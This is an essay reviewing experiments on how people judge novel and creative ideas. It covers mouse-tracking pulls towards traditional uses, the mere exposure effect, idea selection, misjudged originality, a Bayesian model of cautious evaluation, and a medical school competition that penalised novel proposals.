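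Habit is the most natural explanation for the pull with real objects, but unlike with Driftrons, people also know what real objects are good for. A spoon is much better for eating soup than for planting seeds, so someone could hesitate over the second use because it is a worse use, even without a habit. To rule out this explanation, an experimenter would need unusual uses that work as well as the usual ones.

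### Repetition and ideas of one's own

If unfamiliarity holds people back from creative uses of objects, the pull towards traditional uses should weaken as the creative ones become familiar. Reis and Kunde (2024) tested this in *How to overcome biases against creativity*. 67 adults chose between creative and traditional uses as objects came up repeatedly, with some repetitions identical and others only conceptual. The pull towards the traditional use appeared with both kinds of repetition.

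A further experiment with 68 adults included both uses the participants had thought of themselves and uses that came from somebody else. The pull was considerably smaller for people's own creative uses, though it didn't disappear. Reis and Kunde conclude that confidence in an idea may matter more than familiarity with it. That fits the uncertainty explanation, since people who have thought of a use probably have some idea of how it would work. But thinking of a use also ties it to the object in memory more firmly than reading about it does, so habit could explain the result too, if the new association competed weakly with the usual response. People may also like their own ideas more.

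### Seeing an idea a second time

Greul and colleagues found that familiarity did help. They started from the mere exposure effect, which the psychologist Robert Zajonc described in 1968. It is well established that people come to like something more after encountering it repeatedly, even if they don't consciously recognise it. They suggest three ways this effect could favour familiar ideas. A familiar idea is easier to take in, and people may mistake that ease for quality. It may also feel less uncertain, or people may assume that an idea they keep hearing about has other supporters.

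The researchers asked 210 engineers and marketing staff at a large car manufacturer to rate ten ideas, each described in about 50 words, and to say how familiar each one was. Evaluations were 0.20 points higher for every extra point of familiarity on a five-point scale. The analysis adjusted for some ideas being better than others and some employees being more generous, but it couldn't adjust for employees having looked into the kinds of idea they already liked, which would produce the same correlation.

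The employees then rated one of the ten ideas again, chosen at random. Its average value rating rose from 2.59 to 3.57 out of 5. This is a very large rise for reading 50 words twice, and no control group rated a new idea at the same point. Employees might have become more generous by the end of the session, or guessed that the idea was repeated because someone thought it promising.

In the third study, Greul and colleagues randomly assigned students to read either the bicycle idea they would later rate or a different bicycle idea of similar value. The students then spent a few minutes marking green spots on a picture, solving anagrams and doing mental arithmetic before rating an idea on a seven-point scale. Among the 283 students in the analysis, those who had already seen the idea rated it 0.44 points higher (p = .020). The reported p-value and sample size imply a d of roughly 0.28, with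 a 95% interval from about 0.05 to 0.5.

The randomised study provides by far the strongest evidence of the three, and it found by far the smallest effect. Its rise of 0.44 points was about 7% of a seven-point scale, whereas the rise at the car company was about a quarter of a five-point scale. The comparison is loose because different people rated different ideas, but most of the rise at the company probably had other causes.

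Greul and colleagues call the effect a bias because the idea's quality stayed the same. But a student who reads a proposal twice may also understand it better. If the first reading left her confused about how a new bicycle lock would work, her later, higher rating could be more accurate. Checking this would require an outcome to compare the ratings with. The experiment showed that evaluators rate an idea higher when they have seen it before, which concerns subjective novelty. It didn't test whether they rate ideas lower for being new to everyone.

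### Why exposure helped in one case only

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. The students rated a single idea, but Reis and Kunde's participants chose between two uses, and when an object came up again, its traditional use presumably did too. If exposure makes both uses more attractive, it may not change participants' preference between them. Even if the creative use gained more, a handful of extra encounters is very little compared with the thousands of times most adults have eaten with a spoon.

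Rereading a 50-word proposal could also clear up a misunderstanding or answer a doubt, while a two-word use for a household object left less to learn from a second look. The studies also measured different things, and a person may come to rate an idea more highly while the old response still comes to mind first. An experiment that collected both ratings and mouse paths for the same ideas could test this directly.

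One would expect repeated exposure to stop helping at some point. Greul and colleagues found that the benefit shrank at higher levels of familiarity but never became negative. However, their experiments included only one earlier exposure.

### The pull towards self-driving cars

Reis and colleagues found that people were drawn to a self-driving car over an ordinary one, the reverse of what the habit, label and familiarity explanations all imply. They recruited 272 adults online for four preregistered experiments and chose ten product categories, each with a historic, a contemporary and an innovative example. For transport, these were a carriage, a car and a self-driving car. Half of the trials paired the contemporary product with the historic one, and half paired it with the innovative one.

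Before the products appeared in each trial, participants clicked a box to say whether they would select the "traditional" or the "innovative" object. They then moved the cursor to that object as fast as they could. Over 200 trials, paths to the contemporary product bent towards whichever alternative accompanied it. The table gives the size of this extra bending, compared with paths in the opposite direction.

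| Experiment | What participants saw | People analysed | Pull towards historic product (dz) | Pull towards innovative product (dz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pictures, "traditional" or "innovative" | 61 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| 2 | The same, plus the name of the category | 57 | 0.47 | 1.02 |
| 3 | As in 2, but "less innovative" or "more innovative" | 53 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| 4 | As in 3, but with text in place of pictures | 55 | 0.56 | 0.92 |

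The pull towards innovative products was stronger than the pull towards traditional uses in the earlier experiments (dz of about 0.40 to 0.60), while the pull towards historic products was about as strong. Both persisted when the wording and format changed. The analysis followed a preregistered rule and left out 46 people who had fewer than ten valid trials in a condition. Someone who almost always or almost never chose "innovative" would easily have too few valid trials, so the analysis probably lost some of the people with the strongest preferences.

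Participants' choices are further evidence that they didn't dislike the label. In the last three experiments, they chose the more innovative option more often than the less innovative one (dz from 0.25 to 0.59). They chose before seeing any products, so they were mostly choosing between words. "Innovative" doesn't mean quite the same thing as "creative", but it has much the same associations with novelty and risk.

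Reis and colleagues argue that the results for innovations differ from those for creative uses because innovations have been proven feasible. This is plausible, and it fits the weaker pull towards tradition when people judge their own ideas. However, the researchers didn't measure how feasible participants thought the products were. An odd use for a spoon is arguably less uncertain than a self-driving car, because anyone can try it in a minute. The experiments also differ in how strongly the display suggested the usual option. A picture of a spoon brings eating to mind, but nothing on the screen in the innovation experiments suggested a car in the same way.

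Feasibility can't explain the attraction to carriages either, since cars are at least as well proven. Reis and colleagues therefore also propose that people prefer moderate novelty. On this view, liking rises with novelty and then falls, because people enjoy moderate departures from what they expect but find large ones unpleasant. Earlier researchers had reported this pattern for advertisements, tastes and films. In a preliminary study, people had judged the historic and innovative products to be moderately typical of their categories, which is roughly the range this explanation predicts people will prefer.

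A preference for moderate novelty can explain both pulls at once. It can also explain the results for the creative uses, but only if those uses were too novel to be enjoyable, and there was no common scale for comparing their novelty with that of the products. Reis and colleagues propose varying novelty within one experiment to see whether the attraction fades as products become stranger. Varying the stakes would also be useful, because they cite earlier work in which consumers favoured innovative products mainly when failure would have minor consequences, and in their own experiments it had none.

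The design of the task could also explain the result. A carriage was always the traditional object and a self-driving car always the innovative one, but an ordinary car was innovative next to a carriage and traditional next to a self-driving car. Participants could recognise a carriage as "traditional" at a glance, but had to compare a car with the object paired with it before labelling it. That would make paths to the car more curved in both comparisons, even if participants weren't drawn to either object.

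This explanation doesn't account for why the pull towards innovations was larger than the pull towards historic products in all four experiments. It also doesn't explain why movements to the contemporary product took reliably longer in every experiment when the alternative was innovative, but in only one when the alternative was historic. Some of the attraction to the innovations may therefore be real. A simple way to check would be to give each participant only one type of comparison, so that the car keeps the same label throughout.

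### Does a bent path show an attitude?

The same doubt applies to mouse tracking in general. In the Simon task, as *Lost to translation* describes it, people decide whether a digit is smaller or larger than five while the digit appears near one of the two response boxes. When the nearer box is the wrong one, they tend to start towards it and correct themselves once they have worked out the answer. Their paths bend because the digit's position suggests one response and its size requires the other, not because they implicitly prefer one side of the screen.

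Schoemann, O'Hora and colleagues (2020), in *Using mouse cursor tracking to investigate online cognition*, call inferring a mental process from the cursor's path a reverse inference. Attraction to an option may bend the path, but other things can too, so a bent path doesn't necessarily reveal attraction. They also found that more paths are straight when people can wait as long as they like before moving, presumably because they have already made up their minds. This supports the worry about the Driftron experiment, where there was no deadline for starting to move.

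Fischer and Hartmann (2014), in *Pushing forward in embodied cognition*, are stricter still. They accept a curve as a sign of attraction only if the cursor crosses into the other option's half of the screen. A gentler curve might mean only that the decision was hard and came late. Even an average path that crosses over could come from a few trials in which people headed for the wrong target and turned back, while their other movements were direct. Reis and colleagues excluded trials that ended at the wrong product, but that wouldn't remove trials in which people corrected an error along the way.

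In a reply, *Extending the reach of mousetracking in numerical cognition*, Faulkenberry and Rey defend the gentler curves. They argue that, in the theory behind mouse tracking, a difficult decision more or less is a competition between responses, so any bend towards an option reflects some attraction to it. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to measure attitudes. If difficulty and attraction are the same thing, a path that bends towards "eating soup" shows that this response was active in Ruth's mind, but not whether she thought any less of planting seeds.

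All these experiments are more safely read as evidence of competition between responses. In the prompted versions, people were carrying out an instruction while a more practised response got in the way, not expressing a preference. To show that the pull is also an attitude, researchers would need to find that people whose paths bend more also rate creative ideas lower or put less money behind them. Without that link, the paths aren't evidence that habit lowers anyone's final judgement. Participants overcame the pull and reached the creative use within seconds, whereas a buyer like Ruth may have weeks to think about a freezing bin.

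## Recognising a creative idea and choosing it

Experiments in which people choose between ideas come closer to a buyer's final decision than mouse paths do. In several of them, people chose less original ideas (the experiments' usual word for novel) than they could have, even when they could tell which ideas were original. This can happen because originality is only one reason to choose an idea.

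Suppose Ruth compares a freezing bin with an ordinary pedal bin. She gives the freezing bin 6 out of 7 for novelty and 3 for practicality, and the pedal bin 2 and 6. If both qualities matter equally to her, the freezing bin scores higher, at 4.5 to 4.0. If she instead gives practicality 70% of the weight and novelty 30%, the pedal bin scores higher, at 4.8 to 3.9, although her ratings of both bins are unchanged. The pedal bin would also score higher if she kept equal weights but misjudged the freezing bin's novelty as 4, lowering its score to 3.5.

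Someone who saw only Ruth's choice couldn't tell whether she had changed how much weight she gave to novelty and practicality or had misjudged how novel the bin was. The difference matters because a change of weights may suit the task. Ruth might sensibly favour novelty when she fills a shop window and practicality when she fills the shelves, but misjudging the bin's novelty would be a mistake in either case.

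### The best idea and the most creative idea

Rietzschel (2005) describes two relevant experiments in *From Quantity to Quality*, a dissertation at Utrecht University. In one, 55 psychology students spent 15 minutes listing ways to improve teaching in their department, then picked the best idea on their own list. Rietzschel told half of them that a good idea is original and feasible (easy to carry out). He also had some students mark promising ideas or cross out poor ones before choosing, because he suspected that people consider only a few early favourites.

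Neither step reliably helped students choose better ideas. The ideas they chose were not significantly more original or feasible than the average idea on their lists, although they felt fairly certain they had picked the best one. However, each of the six groups had only seven to ten people. Among those who first marked promising ideas, students who knew the criteria chose ideas averaging 2.80 out of 5 for originality, against 2.10 for students who didn't. A larger experiment might have confirmed that difference.

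In the other, more informative experiment, Rietzschel gave 85 students the same 50 ideas and asked some to select the four "best" and others the four "most creative". The students also rated every idea, either before or after choosing. Their average originality ratings correlated closely with those of two trained raters (0.87), so as a group they could tell which ideas were more original.

The whole list averaged 2.18 for originality. Students who looked for the best ideas chose ones averaging 1.96, while those who looked for the most creative chose ones averaging 2.78, a very large difference (d ≈ 1.4). Rating all the ideas first made no reliable difference to the originality of the choices, which suggests that the students hadn't simply overlooked the original ones.

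This is good evidence that the instructions changed how the students weighted the criteria. It is weaker evidence that the students perceived originality correctly, because a correlation between averages can hide individuals' mistakes. It would also not reveal an error that everyone shared, such as rating every idea a point too low.

The experiment also doesn't show that choosing the less original ideas was a mistake. Nobody had told the students that "best" meant original, and those who tried hardest to select the best ideas also reported trying to select feasible and desirable ones. In a 2010 article with Bernard Nijstad and Wolfgang Stroebe, which appears to cover the same experiments, Rietzschel reports that asking participants for creative or original ideas made their choices more original, but also lowered the rated effectiveness of those choices and left participants less satisfied.

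The article attributes the poor selections mainly to a strong preference for feasible and desirable ideas. But the ideas students chose as "best" averaged about 3.00 for feasibility, hardly above the whole list's average of 2.94. Desirability may explain more, since students probably had firm views about which changes to university teaching they wanted.

### Expecting to build the idea

A Dutch experiment shows that having to build an idea can change how children weigh its originality and feasibility. In *Instructing children to construct ideas into products alters children's creative idea selection*, van Broekhoven, Belfi and Borghans (2022) asked 403 children aged 10 to 13 to rate 20 ideas for improving a toy elephant, such as making it larger or having it spit fire. The children rated feasibility by picking one of five faces, from a frown for "very difficult to build" to a smile for "very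 easy", and originality by estimating how many children out of ten would think of the same idea.

The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of the children that they would build their chosen elephant ideas, and the other half that they would build toys for monkeys. Both groups had to select the five most original elephant ideas, then the two most original of those. By the children's own earlier ratings, those who expected to build their elephant ideas chose ones that were 1.16 points more feasible on a five-point scale (d = 1.03) and 0.43 points less original (d = 0.38) than the other group's choices.

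Original ideas tended to be harder to build, so a child who only wanted an easier task would also end up with less original ideas. To separate the effects of originality and difficulty, van Broekhoven and colleagues used a statistical model that estimates how each rating affects the odds of choosing an idea with the other held constant. Combining the model's published figures gives the following weights for each group.

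| Change in the idea | Odds of choosing it, control group | Odds of choosing it, children expecting to build |
|---|---|---|
| One point more feasible | 38% lower | 26% higher |
| One point more original | 20% higher | 3% higher |

In the model, the children who expected to build were nearly indifferent to originality, not averse to it, although the researchers describe the result as a bias against original ideas. The groups differed more on feasibility, which counted against an idea for the control group but in its favour for the children who expected to build. The control group's avoidance of feasible ideas is a bit odd, since the instructions asked only for originality. Perhaps those children took difficulty as a sign that an idea was original.

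The children rated the ideas before hearing about the building task, so the task couldn't have affected those ratings. A child might still have reconsidered how hard a fire-breathing elephant would be to make once she knew she had to make one, but a simpler explanation is that the task changed how the children weighed originality against feasibility. Whether this was a mistake depends on the standard. The children were told to choose the most original ideas, and those who expected to build followed that instruction less well. But their materials were things like paper, glue and plastic straws, so it was reasonable to care about what they could make.

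Adults also change how much weight they give to novelty and usefulness when they only have to rate creativity. In *Evaluating Creativity*, Lloyd-Cox, Pickering and Bhattacharya (2022) asked 121 people to rate the novelty, usefulness and creativity of 48 unusual uses for a table or a shoe and ten real proposals for reviving declining cities. The researchers estimated how strongly each person's creativity ratings depended on their novelty and usefulness ratings.

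When people rated the creativity of the object uses, novelty had an average weight of 0.50 and usefulness −0.11. If one use was a standard deviation more useful than another but equally novel, people rated it about a tenth of a standard deviation less creative. For the city proposals, the weights were 0.41 and 0.22, so people rated the more useful of two equally novel proposals as more creative. People who were more open to experience gave slightly more weight than others to novelty for the object uses, and to usefulness for the proposals. They seem to have been adapting to the task more than following a fixed taste for novelty.

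The object uses were short phrases and the proposals were two paragraphs long, so their practical importance may not be the only reason for the change. The result is still a reason for caution about experiments with spoons and bicycles, because people may care much less about whether a shoe makes a good plant pot than about whether a city's plan will work. Lloyd-Cox and colleagues also found no relation between these weights and people's willingness to take risks, although one might expect a relation if risk aversion made people favour usefulness. However, nobody in the experiment had to choose a proposal or pay for it.

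### Misjudging how original an idea is

Licuanan, Dailey and Mumford (2007) tested misperception most directly, in *Idea evaluation*. They asked 181 American undergraduates to act as a manager at an advertising agency and read emails from six teams, three planning a campaign for a health club and three for spring break holidays. The students then rated the originality of each team's idea from 1 to 5. The researchers had designed the ideas to have low, medium or high originality, and counted 1.5, 3.0 and 4.5 as the correct answers.

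On average, the students' ratings were 1.23 points away from the correct answer for highly original ideas, 0.83 for moderately original ones and 0.91 for unoriginal ones. The researchers report that students tended to underestimate the highly original ideas, which they call a "so what" bias.

Part of this error would occur even without any bias against originality. If an idea deserves 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, a student can overrate it by only half a point but underrate it by up to 3.5. Anyone who is unsure and gives a rating near the middle will underrate the most original ideas and overrate the least original. The unoriginal ideas are a useful comparison because they are equally close to the other end of the scale. The students' error was only 0.32 points larger for the highly original ideas than for the unoriginal ones, so any error specific to high originality is probably much smaller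 than 1.23 points.

A more serious problem is that the ratings treated as correct may have been wrong. Three psychologists had given the highly original ideas an average rating of 4.7 out of 5, but the published example is a health club that gives discounts to members who bring a friend and also offers points towards gift certificates. One member of the fictional team remarks that his old club waived two months' fees when he brought in his sister. A student who rated this idea 3 may have judged its originality more accurately than the psychologists did.

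Licuanan and colleagues also tried to reduce the error. They trained some students to recognise how creative teams work, and had some write a short report on each idea's originality before rating it. They concluded that both steps helped, but neither had a statistically significant overall effect, and the conclusion depends on particular combinations of conditions. For example, the average error for highly original ideas was 0.91 among students who read simpler emails and wrote an originality report, compared with 1.29 in all the other conditions. With so many combinations to compare, some such differences are likely to appear by chance.

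People can also overestimate how novel an idea is. Calic, El Shamy and colleagues (2020), in *Subjective semantic surprise resulting from divided attention biases evaluations*, had 71 people rate 15 uses for a tin can, a brick and a ping-pong ball while tones played every second. One group had to count the rare high-pitched tones and the other could ignore them. Those who counted rated the uses as more novel, at 3.10 out of 5 against 2.92 (p = .018). The difference in usefulness ratings, 3.19 against 3.13, was not statistically significant.

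Calic and colleagues suggest that distracted people think less about an idea, find it more surprising and therefore rate it as more novel. They inferred surprise partly from the counters' wider pupils and never asked anyone about it. But pupils also widen when people work harder, and the counters were doing two tasks at once. Although the counters' pupils were wider overall, they widened less in response to each new use. The researchers take this as a sign that the counters put less effort into judging the uses, which is plausible but doesn't show that they were more surprised.

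The effect itself is also uncertain. It is only about an eighth of the standard deviation of the ratings. The analysis also treated each person's 15 ratings as independent, even though some people give higher ratings than others in general, and this makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If the effect is real, distraction is a less likely explanation for the earlier results, because it should have raised the ratings of creative ideas, and Lee and colleagues' frightened students gave them lower ratings.

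### Results that fit either explanation

In other experiments, people chose or rated whole ideas without separately rating their novelty and practicality. Blair and Mumford (2007), in *Errors in Idea Evaluation*, asked 165 undergraduates to advise a fictional charitable foundation that wanted to expand in new and useful directions. The students chose the better project idea in each of 72 pairs, then recommended ideas for funding. Four doctoral students had already rated the ideas on 12 attributes, and every idea had scored above the midpoint for usefulness.

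Students chose original ideas 40% of the time and risky ones 41% of the time, compared with an average of 48% across all attributes. They preferred ideas that fitted social norms (57%), would bring results quickly (55%) and were easy to understand (53%). But they also preferred ideas that were complex to carry out (54%), and they were least likely to choose ideas whose steps were completely described (33%). A simple preference for safe and easy projects doesn't explain this pattern. Blair and Mumford suggest that complexity may have helped justify the funding, and that fully described ideas may have seemed too obvious.

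The way the researchers paired the ideas may have exaggerated the dislike of originality. In the pairs designed to test originality, they paired an original idea with a less original one that rated highly on other attributes, and participants may have chosen the less original idea for those attributes. The pairing probably also led participants to choose ideas that were easy to understand or fitted social norms more often, because the less original idea would often have been one of these.

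According to the article's summary, students were also more willing to recommend original and risky ideas when the criteria were less strict. Students in the strict condition could recommend only five ideas, while the others could recommend as many as they liked. But in both conditions, students recommended original ideas about 80% as often as the average, so strictness had little effect on how original ideas fared relative to others.

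The students in this experiment may have recognised the original ideas but decided that a foundation shouldn't risk its money on them, or they may not have found those ideas especially original. The researchers favour explanations of the first kind, such as a fear of bad outcomes or a sense of responsibility. They could have tested this by also asking the students to rate the ideas' originality.

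Research on construal level, meaning how abstractly a person thinks about something, has the same difficulty. Abstract thinking tends to focus on why people do something, and concrete thinking on how they do it. Ruth might think of the freezing bin abstractly, as a way to keep a kitchen fresh, or concretely, as a motor, a pedal and a plug. Thinking about the plug may raise practical doubts, so concrete thinking could make a novel idea less attractive.

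In *Construing Creativity* (2014), Mueller, Wakslak and Krishnan found that people thinking abstractly rated a creative idea as more creative than people thinking concretely did, but the two groups didn't differ in their ratings of an uncreative idea. The running shoe experiment didn't include an uncreative idea for comparison. Including one makes it unlikely that the effect came from a general tendency to give higher or lower ratings. Feelings of uncertainty accounted for part of the effect in some experiments but not others. An overall creativity rating can't show whether abstract thinking made the idea seem more novel or more useful, or changed how much each quality counted.

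*The Role of Abstraction* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating these possibilities. The researchers randomly assigned 129 Chinese adolescents to write about either why to maintain a good mood or how to do so. The adolescents then saw pairs of ideas, either uses for a paper cup or ways to help someone in emotional distress, and chose which idea in each pair was more creative. Trained raters had already scored the ideas for creativity, novelty and applicability (how feasible and effective they were).

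Adolescents who wrote about "why" chose ideas with higher creativity scores (p < .001) and higher applicability scores (p < .05), but their choices weren't reliably more novel. The article nevertheless concludes that abstract thinking promotes the choice of novel ideas. If anything, the results suggest that abstract thinking helped the adolescents pick ideas that would work, which is nearly the opposite of the theory that abstract thinkers worry less about practical details. The researchers also lost the data meant to check whether the writing task changed how abstractly people thought, so the task may have affected their choices in some other way.

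In a separate study of 130 adolescents, Li and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure how abstractly the participants usually think. The more abstract thinkers again chose more creative ideas, but not reliably more novel or applicable ones. The researchers acknowledge that the more abstract thinkers may also have been more intelligent, which could explain their choices.

An evaluator's role may affect their judgement much as their way of thinking does. In *Reframing the Decision-Makers' Dilemma* (2018), Mueller, Melwani, Loewenstein and Deal argue that being responsible for a decision puts people in an economic mindset, focused on costs and returns. People in decision-making roles gave lower creativity ratings than others did to ideas with little sign of social approval, but not to ideas with clear signs of it.

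Signs of approval are relevant to whether a product will sell, so Ruth should consider them when she decides what to stock. They are much less relevant to its novelty, because an idea that few people have endorsed may well be newer than a popular one. If a decision-maker's rating falls because she sees the idea as less novel, she is probably making a mistake. If it falls because she now counts likely demand as part of creativity, she is using the word differently. Neither would show that she forecasts demand less accurately than other people. Showing that would require comparing forecasts with actual results.

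## When marking down a novel idea is a mistake

Most new ideas fail, so an evaluator who expects little of a novel one may be right. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) cites an estimate that executives deal with more than 3,000 ideas for every commercial success. That figure covers ideas of every kind, so it can't show that novel ones fail more often than familiar ones. A 2001 study of patents by Lee Fleming provides better evidence. *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), a working paper on the same experiment as the 2016 article, summarises his results. Fleming found that new combinations of technologies were less successful on average, but their success varied more and they produced a disproportionate share of breakthroughs.

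People who try to be original may produce worse ideas. In *The Originality Ostrich Effect*, a preprint with 7,940 participants, creators expected seeking novelty to improve their ideas, but other people rated the results as worse. This supports caution about novel ideas only if the raters judged them fairly, which is in dispute.

### How a careful evaluator would reason

We can use Bayesian statistics to work out how much caution is reasonable. Suppose Ruth, the buyer from the earlier examples, scores products for quality, and past products averaged 5 with a variance of 1 (the standard deviation squared). This is her prior, or what she expects before she looks at a particular product. She then tries the product and forms an impression, which equals its true quality plus random error. The error has a variance of 1 for an ordinary pedal bin, but 4 for the freezing bin, because she has never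 seen how such a product fares in a kitchen.

If quality and error both follow bell curves, her best estimate lies between 5 and her impression:

estimate = 5 + w × (impression − 5), where w = 1 / (1 + error variance).

The weight w is 0.5 for the pedal bin and 0.2 for the freezing bin, so Ruth should trust her impression of the freezing bin less.

| Ruth's impression | Estimate for the pedal bin | Estimate for the freezing bin |
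|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 4.4 |

Caution lowers her estimate for the freezing bin by 0.9 points if the bin impresses her, and raises it by 0.9 points if it doesn't. Over many products, her estimates average 5 for both novel and familiar ones, so she isn't penalising novelty overall.

She will still underrate the best novel products. If a product's true quality is 7, her estimates will average 6.0 if it is familiar and 5.4 if it is novel. If its true quality is 3, they will average 4.0 if it is familiar and 4.6 if it is novel. Stories about rejected breakthroughs are therefore weak evidence of bias. The University of Utah's *The fate of novel ideas* gives the example of hand sanitising, which 19th-century hospitals took years to adopt. Even reasonable evaluators would reject some breakthroughs, and few people remember the bad novel ideas that evaluators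 overrated.

A bias would lower the average rating of novel ideas. If Ruth took half a point off every novel product, the freezing bin would get 5.1 after an impression of 8 and 3.9 after an impression of 2, and her estimates for novel products would average 4.5. Researchers can look for bias by comparing novel and familiar ideas of equal quality. They need to include poor ideas as well as good ones, because caution alone lowers the ratings of good ones.

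Even a lower average rating for novel products isn't always a mistake. Suppose novel products really are worse, with an average quality of only 4, and Ruth knows this. She should then start from 4, and an impression of 8 would lead her to an estimate of 4.8. A novel product with a true quality of 5 would get 4.2 on average, while an equally good familiar product would get 5. This is a bias in the sense that she rates equally good products differently, but her estimates for novel products as a whole would be right on average. She would be making a systematic mistake only if novel products turned out better on average than she had predicted.

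Fleming also found that the success of novel combinations varies more, which works in favour of novel ideas. If the quality of novel products has a variance of 4 rather than 1, Ruth has more reason to believe that an impressive one is really good. The weight she gives her impression rises to 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.5, and an impression of 8 gives 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6.0. This is higher than the 5.6 in the table, even though she now expects novel products to be worse.

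### Medical researchers and novel proposals

Boudreau and colleagues tried to measure the effect of novelty with quality held fixed, in a real competition at an American medical school. The school invited research ideas on an endocrine disease and offered $2,500 to each of 12 winners. It received 150 proposals, and 142 of its researchers each scored 15 of them from 1 to 10. They rated likely impact, whereas the people who rated a running shoe in the 2012 study judged how creative it was. The organisers assigned random batches of proposals to the evaluators and kept the names of authors and evaluators secret.

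To measure novelty, a librarian labelled each proposal with about 12 terms from a standard medical vocabulary. The researchers then calculated what share of the possible pairs of terms had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of medical research. With 12 terms there are 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs, so a proposal with 11 new pairs would score 17%. This measures objective novelty, but narrowly. It would miss a new theory about a well-studied pair of topics and count a pointless combination as novel.

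The expected score was 2.67 points lower for the most novel proposal than for the least novel (standard error 0.64). The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of the difference. Among less novel proposals, scores rose with novelty, which resembles the preference for moderate novelty that Reis and colleagues proposed.

Evaluators were assigned to proposals at random, so novel proposals didn't systematically go to harsher evaluators. But novelty can't be assigned at random, so the novel proposals may have differed in quality from the others. Boudreau and colleagues tried to account for this by adjusting for the author's publications and citations, the proposal's topics and length, and its numbers of references and figures. Most of these describe the author or the presentation rather than the idea. They had this information for only 689 of the 2,130 scores, which is about 50 proposals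 at around 14 scores each.

The researchers' main defence is that the result barely changed when they added more variables. In the working paper, a list of nearly 30 variables accounted for 71% of the differences between proposals that any such list could have explained. This offers limited reassurance because, with about 50 proposals, nearly 30 unrelated variables would be expected to account for more than half of the differences by chance.

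The size of the penalty also depends heavily on the analysis. In the 2016 article's summary statistics, novelty and score have a correlation of only −0.03, so a proposal one standard deviation more novel scores about 0.08 points lower before any adjustment. The difference is 0.24 points in the working paper's main analysis, enough to lower a proposal by about seven places out of 150, and about 0.77 points in the article's. All three estimates show a penalty, but the large one comes from the smaller sample and the longer list of adjustments.

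If the penalty really is 2.67 points, caution about noisy impressions can't explain it alone. With the weights from Ruth's example, caution would produce a penalty that large only if the proposals were almost nine points better than the evaluators expected, on a scale that spans only nine points. The evaluators must have expected less of highly novel proposals or been biased against them.

The evaluators may have been right to expect less of very novel proposals. They also rated feasibility, and adjusting for those ratings reduced the penalty for novelty by 23%. Boudreau and colleagues accept that novelty may be inseparable from lower average quality, and they didn't follow the proposals to see which would have succeeded. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that experts gave very novel proposals lower scores, but it doesn't show whether those scores were too low.

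The experiment controlled for quality much better when measuring the effect of subjective novelty, because evaluators from different fields scored the same proposal. Those whose publications were furthest from its topic scored it about a point higher than those whose publications were closest. Greul and colleagues' findings on familiarity would suggest the opposite. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists noticed more faults. If so, an evaluator who knows less about an idea may be too generous to it, and something other than personal unfamiliarity must cause the penalty for objective novelty.

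### Why people disagree about novel ideas

Evaluators may also mark down a novel idea because other people disagree about it. Wayne Johnson and Devon Proudfoot tested this in five studies published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024.

One study used 1,088 business pitches from the television programme *Shark Tank*. A group of 1,927 people rated the pitches' novelty, and another 1,000 rated the value of the 250 most novel and the 250 least novel. Erman reports in *Why New Ideas Are Always Controversial* that the value ratings were 7.28% more variable for the most novel pitches than for the least novel.

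A second study used 523 audience evaluations of films from the Sundance Film Festival. Ratings varied more in the festival's experimental categories than in its conventional ones, although a film can divide an audience for reasons other than novelty, such as gore. Another study used abstract art, as Nautilus reports in *Why We Reject New Ideas* (2024).

In the most informative study, hospitality workers judged how well 40 sandwiches would sell, and disagreed more about the unusual ones. The researchers also asked how successful the sandwiches would be at a restaurant "specializing in sandwiches no one has tried before". This time there was more disagreement about the conventional sandwiches.

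Interviewed by Swift in *We already knew there's a bias against creativity*, Johnson puts the average effect across the studies at d = 0.63, which means roughly three quarters of the novel ideas divided people more than the average familiar idea did. The percentage for the pitches can still be small, because d measures the gap relative to how much ideas usually vary in the disagreement they cause.

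People who are as careful as Ruth may disagree less about something that is harder to judge. Suppose many buyers form separate impressions of the same bin and then use her formula. The variance of their estimates is w² × error variance, which is 0.5² × 1 = 0.25 for the pedal bin and 0.2² × 4 = 0.16 for the freezing bin. Their impressions of the freezing bin differ more, but each buyer gives their impression so little weight that the estimates are closer together.

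This result reverses if buyers judge pedal bins with an error variance below 0.25. If they judged them almost perfectly, with an error variance of 0.1, their estimates would have a variance of only 0.08, and they would disagree more about the freezing bin. People probably judge the prospects of even a conventional business pitch with a much larger error variance than 0.25, so the extra disagreement that Johnson and Proudfoot found probably has another cause.

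The buyers might not be cautious enough. If they gave their impressions of both bins a weight of 0.5, the variance for the freezing bin would be 0.5² × 4 = 1.0, four times that for the pedal bin.

Johnson and Proudfoot instead prefer the explanation that people compare the same novel idea with different reference points. One buyer might think of the freezing bin as an expensive bin, and another as a cheap freezer. In his interview with Nautilus, Johnson describes an older experiment by the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, in which people decided whether the United States should intervene in an imaginary country. Those who had first read about the Second World War were more supportive of intervening than those who had read about Vietnam.

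Ruth's formula can include this if buyers start from different priors. Suppose their starting points have a variance of 0.5 for both bins. The starting point gets whatever weight the impression doesn't, so the variance rises by 0.5² × 0.5 for the pedal bin and 0.8² × 0.5 for the freezing bin. The totals are about 0.38 and 0.48, so the freezing bin now causes more disagreement. The gap would be wider if novel ideas also brought more varied comparisons to mind.

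The sandwich study supports this explanation, because changing the reference point reversed the pattern. But the limits of the rating scale could also explain the results. Johnson told Swift that novel ideas received usefulness ratings that were lower on average and more varied, a combination he considers statistically surprising. Ratings near the top of a scale have little room to vary, so a lower average can produce more variation by itself. The conventional sandwiches may also have received lower ratings when people imagined them in a restaurant for untried sandwiches.

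Results from science are mixed. Boudreau and colleagues found no more disagreement about novel proposals than about others, and took this as evidence against the idea that novelty merely makes judgements noisier. That doesn't follow, because careful evaluators may agree more when their impressions are noisier, as Ruth's example shows.

*Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (Zhang and Evans, 2025) used four language models to measure how unexpected the wording was in the abstracts of 8,005 conference papers. Reviewers differed more over the most surprising papers than over the least surprising ones, but the difference was statistically significant with only two of the four models. Surprising papers also received slightly higher average ratings, unlike the novel proposals at the medical school. But the correlation was as low as 0.03, and finished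 papers, unlike proposals, give reviewers results to judge.

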